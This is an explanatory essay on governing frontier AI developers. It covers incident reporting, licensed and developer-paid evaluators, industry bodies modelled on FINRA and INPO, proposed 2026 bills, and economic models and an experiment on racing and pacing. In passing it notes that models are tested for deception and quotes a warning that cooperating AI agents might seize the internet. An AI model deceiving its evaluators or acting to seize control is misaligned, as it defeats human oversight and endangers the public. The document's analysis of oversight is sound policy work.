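A company that has a dangerous failure usually learns enough to fix its own system. Telling others mostly helps its rivals, while the company risks lawsuits, bad publicity and lost customers.

Suppose six developers each have one safety failure a year. Reporting it costs a developer $50 million but saves each of the other five $30 million, because they can fix the same weakness. If everyone reports, each developer pays $50 million and saves $150 million. But each would do better by staying silent while the rest report, so without an agreement all six may stay silent. A duty to report would leave each of them $100 million better off than if nobody reported, before counting any benefit to the public.

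There are so few frontier developers that they might share incident reports without a law, by refusing to share with any developer that withholds its own. But a developer with nothing to report looks the same as one that is hiding something. A legal duty to report has the same problem, so the authority needs a way to detect unreported incidents. If it would discover one hidden failure in ten, the fine would have to exceed $500 million to outweigh the $50 million a developer might save by hiding one. Anderljung and colleagues proposed audits, site investigations and whistleblower protection, all of which could raise the chance of discovery and allow a smaller fine.

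Mandatory reporting can also backfire, because a company that must report every danger it finds has a reason to look less hard, and employees who fear blame may put less in writing. The authority can reduce that fear by keeping reports confidential and sharing the lessons without naming the company, which also limits the harm that reporting does to the company. To keep companies looking for dangers, the law can specify tests they must run, as certification does.

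### Why the two are proposed together

Certification can test only for dangers that somebody has thought of, and even then it may miss rare ones. If a flaw shows up once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of finding it. After release, at 10 million conversations a day, the flaw would appear about ten times a day.

Users also find abilities and flaws that developers did not know to test for. They discovered that some models solve problems much better when told to reason step by step. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, one user found a meaningless string of characters that made it malfunction. Anderljung and colleagues added that a model can gain abilities after release when someone connects it to new tools or trains it further. They therefore suggested repeating a lighter risk assessment regularly, for example every three months, and using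 incident reports to keep it up to date.

Each reported failure can become a test for the next model. This partly answers the objection, which Anderljung and colleagues took seriously, that early rules may lock in outdated ideas of what is dangerous. Requiring approval lets the authority act on the reports by changing the conditions of release or withdrawing its permission.

The first report of a catastrophic flaw may come after the catastrophe. Reports of near misses may give some warning, and a developer can release a model to a small group before offering it to everyone. Both precautions work only if the developer can still restrict or withdraw the model. Once a model has been published for anyone to download, a report can still warn people about a flaw, but the developer can't recall the copies, so any check on such a model has to come before release.

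## Private evaluators, industry bodies and agreed limits on speed

Many people want outsiders to check frontier AI developers without having a government agency approve every model. They disagree about who should do this and who should pay for it. Others think checks are not enough while developers are racing each other, and want the developers to agree to slow down.

### Disclosure with outside verification

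The lightest of these schemes lets developers write their own safety rules, but requires them to publish the rules and show evidence that the rules work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends this approach, which California follows in SB 53. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, led the work. The report argues that developers should design the precautions, since they have much of the relevant expertise, and that public bodies should verify their claims. Governments can then use what they learn to write better rules.

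Ziosi and colleagues want California to build on SB 53 by strengthening its system of evaluators, making sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that automates AI research. Co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the advisers, has joined OpenAI.

When auditors check a developer against its own rules, the developer can pass by setting weak rules. If auditors penalise broken promises, its lawyers will advise it to promise less.

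The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require two kinds of check. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own safety framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether the framework was good enough.

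### Licensed evaluators that compete

The second check resembles a proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argued that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI and keep them up to date. Instead, a government would decide what results it wanted, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the results.

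Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator applying for a licence would have to show the Commerce Department its methods and prove its independence from the AI industry. Once hired, the evaluator could see the developer's unredacted records and talk to the developer's staff. At least every six months, it would send a report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the findings first. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce.

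Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation supports the bill because it leaves technical methods to specialists who can change them as AI changes. King expects competition to reward good evaluators, since no developer wants an evaluator with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. But developers may also avoid evaluators with a reputation for being strict.

He also points out two gaps. A company could spend far more than $10 billion on research and escape the strictest checks because it had no revenue yet. The department could raise the amount of computing that defines a frontier model but not lower it, even if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing.

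The bill's public goal is loose because it accepts precautions if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $500 billion of expected benefits could therefore pass with $400 billion of expected harm, even if the benefits went to its customers and the harm fell on other people. The evaluator would also have to estimate both figures, and a developer could answer a bad safety finding by claiming larger benefits.

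### Evaluators paid by the firms they judge

Economists have tested what happens when companies choose and pay their own inspectors. The Indian state of Gujarat required polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system and left the rest to hire auditors as before.

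Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements, without warning the auditor, to check the reports. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit on particles in the air, while the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories they audited also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average.

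Because the researchers chose the factories at random, the new system almost certainly caused the improvement. But they changed several things at once, so the experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, the repeat measurements and the pay.

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel studied competition among inspectors using about 28 million vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 garages in New York State. The state limited what garages could charge, so they could not compete freely on price. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars, even after the researchers allowed for differences between the cars. These garages were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed.

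The study was observational, and garages in crowded areas may differ in other ways. But garages lost customers after failing their cars, which fits the explanation that they were lenient to keep business. This is a direct problem for regulatory markets, because garages competed for drivers by making the test worse.

Suppose an AI evaluator earns $20 million a year from one developer. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, that client is worth $200 million. A harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, so it costs the evaluator $60 million on average. Suppose also that the government would revoke the evaluator's licence for a lenient report, and that the evaluator would then lose the full $200 million. A harsh but honest report is more profitable only if the chance of getting caught for a lenient one is above 60/200, or 30 per cent.

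With five such clients, the evaluator would have $1 billion to lose along with its licence, and the chance of getting caught would need to be only 6 per cent. An evaluator with many clients is therefore freer to upset one of them. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts only about five frontier developers. If several evaluators compete for five clients, most will depend heavily on one or two, and if a single evaluator gets all five, there is no competition.

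The FRONTIER Act would bar developers from tying an auditor's pay for the yearly audit to its result, and would leave conflict-of-interest rules for licensed evaluators to the Commerce Department. This helps, but a developer that dislikes a report can still hire someone else next time. The department could order a further assessment to check an evaluator's findings, the bill's closest equivalent to Gujarat's repeat measurements. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a fund that all developers contribute to would copy more of what worked in Gujarat.

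The bill would also protect licensed evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. This protection might persuade good evaluators to take on risky work, but it would also remove one of their reasons to be careful.

Repeating an AI evaluation may be harder than repeating a measurement of a chimney's emissions. Two competent testers can get different results about a model's abilities because they use different prompts or give it different tools, so a dishonest evaluator could pass off leniency as a difference in method. The Institute for Security and Technology suggested that, because there are so few developers, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. That team would need enough staff,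 because if the law lets a developer release its model when testers miss a deadline, understaffing could leave the public unprotected.

### A single body for the industry

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a single standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, oversees it. Most firms that sell securities to the public must belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, so they can't choose a more lenient supervisor.

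According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would give the body their models up to 30 days before release. It would test them for dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, and for deception. Developers would take part voluntarily at first, but would later have to go through the process to release a model in the United States. The scheme could then amount to certification by a private organisation, depending on what the body could refuse. The White House was reviewing a similar plan that month.

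A single body isn't tempted to please customers who might otherwise switch to a rival, but its members still fund it. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that public members of such a body's board could gradually come to side with the industry, even if they outnumbered the companies' representatives. The Council wanted neutral funding for defining "safe" and industry funding for shared testing equipment. A body with early access to every frontier model would also be an obvious target for spies.

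Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, prefers the example of accounting in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026). He describes how the profession set up an international standards committee in 1973 and ran it as a club for 25 years. In 2001, under pressure from the American securities regulator, a new board replaced the committee, with full-time members who had given up their ties to accounting firms. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards. Gadinis wants a similar board to write AI standards and separate auditors to check that developers follow them.

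Gadinis distrusts a government regulator because, after a Supreme Court ruling in June, the president can dismiss the head of almost any federal agency at will. His alternative still needs government help. In his own history of the accountants, they reformed their standard-setting body only after a regulator refused to recognise its rules. Independent standards also don't change auditors' incentives if developers choose and pay the auditors.

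### How nuclear operators inspect one another

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) uses the industry's own staff more than FINRA does. American electricity companies founded it in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

About every two years, INPO inspects each plant, spending roughly two weeks on site. The inspection team includes INPO staff as well as engineers and operators from other companies. They watch crews at work, examine maintenance and compare what they see with standards above the legal minimum. People who run reactors can spot bad habits that an official reading the paperwork might miss.

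INPO then discusses its findings with the company's chief executive and grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It does not publish the grades, but chief executives learn how their plants compare at a private annual meeting, so a bad grade embarrasses the person who can order changes.

The grades also affect insurance premiums. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the electricity companies, requires its members to belong to INPO and takes their grades into account. This gives the insurer a detailed judgement of each plant from people who have seen it operate, information that AI insurers still lack.

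INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and can close them. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of INPO, describes how much this matters. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but peer pressure failed to make its owner do enough until the commission intervened. In March 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and its top executives soon left.

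Reactors ran more reliably in the following decades, but the commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused.

Rees took his title from the companies' belief that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. AI developers may share some of that belief, but they could also win customers from a rival that had an accident. Most electricity companies in the 1980s had local monopolies, so they lost little by letting an engineer from another company inspect their plants. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic would see secrets worth billions of dollars. AI developers could copy the insurance and the private grades, but they would probably need inspectors who work for none of them.

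### Agreements to slow down

Evaluators can find a danger, but a developer under pressure may not have time to fix it. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* both argue that pacing, or deliberately slowing capability development, would provide that time. Amodei warned in September that agents working together might be able to seize the whole internet in six months to a year, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

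In his essay of 12 September 2026, he sets out three steps. First, developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Developers would then coordinate with one another on the pace of progress, and finally governments would cooperate across borders. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed only to the first step, and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match it.

The order makes sense because a developer will slow down only if it can tell that its rivals are slowing down too. An evaluator inside a rival could confirm that the rival had not secretly started a larger training run. The developers would also need to agree on what to limit. A cap on computing is fairly easy to check, but a developer could get around it by finding more efficient training methods. A minimum gap between releases is even easier to check, but it leaves developers free to race internally,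 where the Hugging Face breach began.

Competition law is another obstacle. If rivals agree to delay their products, customers get less choice, and a court may treat the agreement as an illegal cartel even when its purpose is safety. Congress could create an exception, though Jensen Huang opposes one. The exception would have to be narrow, because developers could use meetings about safety to agree on prices.

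The government could limit the pace by law instead. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A legal pause would avoid the cartel problem and bind developers that refused to join an agreement. President Trump, who could veto the bill, has dismissed calls to slow down as "negative forces".

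### The proposals in December 2026

Most current proposals combine private evaluators with some public power. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies approved by the attorney general certify developers that volunteered, and would have given those developers a defence against some lawsuits. California's AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and rules on their conduct.

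| Proposal | Developers it covers | Evaluator | Who pays the evaluator | Who could stop a release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** | Reporting for all frontier developers; audits and licensed evaluation for larger ones | Auditors, and private bodies with a Commerce Department licence | The developer, which also chooses | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | In House committees; Trahan is revising it |
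| **Senate draft** | Developers of the most advanced models | Still in dispute | No published terms | The government, subject to a court challenge | No published text; talks stalled in September |
| **Anthropic's draft** | Developers of very large models with over $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research | Private bodies on a Commerce Department register | The developer may, if pay does not depend on the result | A federal judge, at the department's request | Private draft; Anthropic promised changes |
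| **Illinois SB 315** | Large frontier developers | Independent auditors | Presumably the developer | No approval needed before release | Law; audits start in 2028 |
| **California SB 813, as introduced** | Developers that volunteer | Private bodies with state approval | Presumably the developer | Nobody; certification is voluntary | Introduced in 2025 |
| **California AB 1405** | Auditors, not developers | Auditors on a state register | Whoever commissions the audit | Nobody | Gadinis wrote in September that California had registered the inspectors |
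| **White House Accord** | Its six signatories | External auditors | The signatory | Nobody | Voluntary; signatories promised to hire auditors by 31 December |

The White House Accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September, relies most on trust. Signatories hire their own auditors and face no legal penalty for ignoring them, so the accord has almost none of the protections that the researchers added in Gujarat. The Associated Press reported that it also calls for internal controls and a board committee at each company.

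In the Senate, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a requirement that developers design their products to prevent catastrophes. They disagree mainly about who should run the safety tests, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the two had not reached an agreement by late September. Cruz still hopes for one in the new Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

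The FRONTIER Act would also override state rules on audits and incident reports, including those in Illinois and California. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that Trahan's revision would override only weaker state laws and would add audits of AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes, so Trahan may go ahead without him.

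Critics of Anthropic's draft bill objected mainly to its rules on who could stop a model. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. In June, for example, the department used export controls against two Anthropic models without going to court. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

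A judge would protect developers from a president who wanted to punish them, a reasonable worry for a company that the Pentagon banned in February. But a judge may act too slowly when a model is dangerous. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act first, with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, and let the developer challenge it afterwards. The Secretary would then have to justify the order at a hearing, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill would also make this process the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, closing some existing routes.

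Both bills set the threshold at a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. They also leave the burden of proof with the government, whereas Hinton's proposal would put it on the developer.

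## What models and experiments say about racing on capability

Supporters of an agreed slowdown believe that rivalry pushes developers to take risks that none of them would take alone. Economists and AI researchers have examined this belief with formal models, and two researchers have also run an experiment in which people competed in a simple race.

### Cutting safety to finish first

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published one of the first of these models, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In the model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

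A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e measures how much the team minds losing. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0, both know this, and e is 0.5. The leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.4 without giving the rival a reason to overtake it. To win against 0.4, the rival would have to cut its own safety to just below 0.2, so winning would be worth about 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5), so the rival gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the rival could win with a safety level just below 0.3, which is better than the 0.25 it would get from losing. The leader therefore stays at 0.4, and the race ends in disaster 60 per cent of the time.

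The table shows the average risk of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 0.5, with n for the number of teams.

| What each team knows | Safety level (at most 1) | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | μ/(ne) | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | c/(1 + (n − 1)e) | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | The winner's lead divided by e | 23% | 45% |

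In this model, more teams raise the risk because each has a smaller chance of winning and the leader usually has a closer rival. Knowing more about the teams' capabilities also raises it. A team that doesn't know where it stands may already be ahead, and if it is, cutting corners would only spoil a win it was going to get anyway. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a close rival has to cut its own safety to stay ahead.

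Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own. In their model, teams are always safest when they know neither, but teams that know both can be safer than teams that know only their own. When μ is 1 instead of 2, for example, two teams that know both run a risk of 42 per cent, and two that know only their own run a risk of 56 per cent.

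Extra competitors can also reduce the risk slightly. If μ is 1, e is only 0.1 and teams know their own capability, a third team lowers the risk from 39.4 to 37.5 per cent. The winner of a larger field is likely to be more capable, and a more capable team can take more precautions and still win.

### When a disaster would ruin every developer

The teams in the 2016 model choose once and cannot react to one another. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that watch each other and can change their speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing).

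Safety research raises the safety threshold at a fixed speed g, which is slower than capability grows when firms race. There is no risk of disaster while the leading firm's capability stays at or below this threshold. Once it passes the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster, which may grow as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β.

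Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed g. If both firms race instead, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β), because each gains from its own extra progress and loses from the other's. A firm whose rival will race regardless compares the hazard with (1 − g)α, since slowing down would reduce its own progress without slowing the rival. There are three possible outcomes, depending on whether the hazard is below both amounts, between them, or above both.

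If α is 10 per cent a year, β is 6 per cent a year, and safety advances half as fast as capability can, the two cutoffs are 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2 per cent a year and 0.5 × 10 = 5 per cent a year. For simplicity, the hazard in this example is the same at any distance above the threshold.

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Outcome for two firms that start level at the threshold |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | They race, and lasting pacing is impossible |
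| 2% to 5% | They may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 5% | They can pace, and racing forever is no longer stable |

Rivals can thus restrain themselves without any law if the danger to their own profits is great enough. But the firms in this model ignore everyone else's losses, and they would still race at a hazard of just under 2 per cent a year, or about 18 per cent over ten years. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier if they counted some of the harm to society.

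An agreement or a law could do the most good in the middle range, where both firms would earn more by pacing but neither can achieve this by slowing down on its own. Below 2 per cent, each firm would break a voluntary agreement as soon as it could, so only enforcement would keep the agreement in place.

Faster safety research favours pacing. If safety advanced at 80 per cent of racing speed, the cutoffs would fall to 0.8 and 2 per cent. Patience also favours pacing if the hazard grows as firms race further ahead. But firms already far beyond the threshold may keep racing even where pacing was once possible, because safety would take too long to catch up.

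### What developers know about one another

Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between building a model and releasing it, during which the rival cannot see the model. A firm that breaks the agreement can race unnoticed for the length of the lag and keep the lead it builds. Pacing is impossible below the lower cutoff even without a lag, and possible above the upper cutoff however long the lag is. Between the two cutoffs, it is possible only if the lag is short.

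In the example above, with a discount rate of 8 per cent a year, the longest lag that still allows pacing is about three years at a hazard of 2.5 per cent and about seven months at 2.1 per cent. AI may move much faster. If every rate were ten times as high, the limits would shrink to three and a half months and about three weeks. A developer that kept new models in-house for six months would therefore allow pacing at the original rates but not at the faster ones. Evaluators working inside each company, as Amodei proposes, could shorten the lag.

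This appears to contradict the 2016 model, where knowing more about rivals usually makes things worse, but teams in the two models can do different things with the information. In the 2016 model, a team learns how close the race is and then makes one final choice, so the information can only change how much risk it takes. In the 2026 model, a firm that sees its rival speed up can speed up too. A rival that expects this response has less reason to speed up.

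Quick information can still do harm when trust is low. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until each stops for good. Only further development is dangerous, so the risk ends when both have stopped. Each firm learns of the other's stop after a random delay and fears that the other may be a type that never stops.

One of their examples has a hazard of 1 a year, which gives a 63 per cent chance of disaster within a year of racing. If news takes two years on average, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is willing to stop:

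- Below about 9 per cent, neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.
- Between about 9 and 17 per cent, willing firms may all stop at once or may all race forever.
- Above about 17 per cent, stopping first can pay, and endless racing between two willing firms becomes less likely as trust grows.

Such a low level of trust is enough only because the danger is so great. At a lower hazard of 0.6 a year, endless racing would be the only outcome if trust were below about 38 per cent.

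Suppose trust is just over 8 per cent. If news that a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average, the firms can still agree to stop on the same day. With a shorter delay they can't, because each would rather keep going until it sees that the other has stopped, and it loses little by waiting when news is quick. Cooperation becomes possible again once the delay falls below about seven months, because a firm that stops first can expect a willing rival to follow soon. A monitoring scheme that shortens the delay but leaves it above seven months could therefore be worse than none, though only within a narrow band of trust.

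### How fast three labs would go

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a race among three labs. The race starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. Reaching the end early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three.

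Gan assumed a racing time of 18 months and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, both taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then set the strength of the rivalry so that racing labs would choose to spend half their computing on capability research. The model therefore shows how strong the rivalry would have to be to make labs finish in 18 months, and what would happen if something weakened it, but it can't show that real labs would finish that fast.

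| Case | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate choices, but no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all, set to maximise joint profit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule for all, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The result follows from how each lab judges one more month of delay. Under a common rule, the labs accept the month if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least the monthly discount rate r, which Gan sets at 0.25 per cent. A racing lab demands

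Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the labs stand to gain. With three labs, κ at 0.075 a month and π at 0.5, this comes to about 8.3 per cent, or 33 times as much.

Of the 8.3 per cent, discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points. The hazard externality adds 0.5, because each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its speed creates. The contest adds the remaining 7.5.

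The contest's share of the total risk is less clear. Removing the contest eliminates 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if Gan does it first, but only 39 per cent if he removes the hazard externality first. The average is 65 per cent, and it falls to 44 per cent when he assumes a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times as much relative weight to everything it gains from speed.

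Requiring more safety work helps less than one might expect, because labs respond to the lower danger by doing more capability research. If a law made every lab raise the share of its computing used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, labs would raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, and the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 per cent. With a common rule on speed, the same safety work would cut the risk to 4 per cent. Because labs respond this way, Gan expects the White House Accord at best to lower risk without slowing the race.

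Certification could do more than a spending rule if it slowed all the labs at the same time. It would have to cover training as well as release, because in Gan's model part of the danger comes from training stronger models.

A lab that slows down alone achieves about a quarter of what the common rule would. If it cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk is still 57 per cent.

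In the model, labs would slow to the same pace as under the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance all of them, so each would bear the whole hazard its research added. Gan warns that real releases are late and incomplete, and that they also reach foreign rivals. The model also leaves out criminals who misuse what the labs publish.

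Risk also rises with the number of labs. In Gan's model, two labs race for about 28 months with a 53 per cent risk, while four or five finish in under 15 months with an 81 per cent risk. Each added lab brings its own computing. Gan reports that *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, instead divides a fixed pool of resources among developers and finds that dividing it among more of them shifts a larger share towards speed. In both models a fragmented industry is more dangerous, although both assume that being first is worth a great deal.

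### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each player played a company racing against one other player. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one.

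In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each earned 1 point if both chose safe development and 2 points if both chose unsafe. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and the two shared the prize if they tied.

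A player who won after always choosing unsafe had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing all the points from the race, depending on the group. A winner who chose unsafe half the time faced half that risk. Losers did not face this risk, and one player's unsafe choices could not cause a disaster for the other.

Players chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group and 56 per cent in both the 60 and 90 per cent groups. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, but they found no difference. They also predicted that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but found no sign that it did.

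The rules may explain why the level of risk mattered so little. One unsafe choice was enough to beat a player who always chose safe, and in a nine-round race it carried only a 10 per cent risk of losing everything, even in the 90 per cent group.

The clearest other pattern the researchers found was imitation. The odds of an unsafe choice roughly doubled after the opponent had made one. This fits the idea that one careless developer makes others careless, but the researchers warn that they can't show cause and effect, because each choice also depends on everything that came before it.

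The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often only in some versions of the analysis, and mainly after rounds in which both players had chosen the safe one. In the simplest version, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose the unsafe option.

The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing the first results, and about two-thirds of its players came from South Africa, compared with a third in the other groups. The difference between 64 and 56 per cent may therefore partly reflect who took part. A bigger limitation is that every player had a rival, so the experiment shows how people respond to one another in a race but can't show whether competition made anyone less careful. The players also had a few pounds at stake, while a developer has billions.

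### The assumptions that decide the answer

The models' most important assumption is that a disaster would ruin the developers themselves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms slow down only to protect their own profits. If an agent breaks into a stranger's computers and its developer stays in business, the risk to the developer's profits is close to zero, so the firms race. Liability could slow them by making the developer pay for the damage. The models therefore give more reason to expect voluntary restraint when the danger is extinction than when it is a large but survivable accident.

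The value of coming first matters nearly as much. In Gan's model, halving the contest's sensitivity to speed lowers the racing risk from 75 to 49 per cent, and doubling it raises the risk to 81 per cent. If customers can easily move to a better AI model that arrives six months later, developers have less reason to hurry. Rules that make it easier to switch suppliers might therefore improve safety even if they contain no safety requirements.

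A third assumption is that safety and speed conflict. The 2016 model builds this in by subtracting safety from capability. But some work may improve both safety and capability, such as making an agent follow instructions reliably. Slowing down also helps only if people use the time to learn about safety. Gan found that if safety knowledge did not grow, delay would raise the risk, because the world would be exposed to each dangerous model for longer. In that case, even a rule common to all labs would leave them at full speed.

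Rivalry does not always add much risk. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms that see each other's decisions immediately never stop earlier than a firm without an effective rival would, but they may stop only slightly later. In an example where better technology lowers production costs, the lone firm stops at a capability of 0.511 and the two rivals stop at 0.588 at most. For some kinds of profit, the rivals' upper limit is the same as the lone firm's stopping point.

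None of these models includes customers who choose a product because it is safer. Gan leaves customer revenue out of the labs' payoff, so his results are not evidence against the claim that buyers reward careful developers. Johannes Hörner's *Reputation and Competition* (2002) shows how buyers can do this. Customers in his model see only imperfect signs of a firm's effort, but they can leave for a rival when they are disappointed. The threat of losing them keeps good firms working hard, and that threat would not exist without rivals.

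Suppose a developer can make its agents more reliable for $10 million and earns $100 in profit from each customer. Without competitors, the improvement attracts 50,000 new customers and brings in $5 million, so the developer doesn't make it. With a competitor, the improvement also wins 150,000 customers from the other firm and brings in $20 million, so the developer makes it. But if competition has also pushed profit per customer down to $25, the same 200,000 customers bring in only $5 million, and the developer again doesn't make the improvement. In Klein and Leffler's reputation model, too, the incentive to maintain quality weakens when competition lowers profit per customer.

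## What happened to safety when other industries became more competitive

Models of a race show how competition could make firms careless, but not how often it does. Governments have several times made a dangerous industry more competitive while keeping its safety rules, and economists have studied what happened to accidents and deaths afterwards.

### Airlines after 1978

Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled American airlines' fares and routes, so airlines competed on service rather than price. Congress then let them choose their own fares and routes, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to regulate safety. Critics feared that airlines would fund lower fares by cutting maintenance and training, which passengers can't see.

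Nancy Rose, an economist at MIT, reviewed the evidence in *Fear of Flying?* (1991). Large airlines had 54 per cent fewer accidents per million flights in the decade after deregulation than in the decade before. A passenger's chance of dying on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, counted an average of 6.3 fatal accidents a year before deregulation and 3.8 after it, although airlines were carrying many more people.

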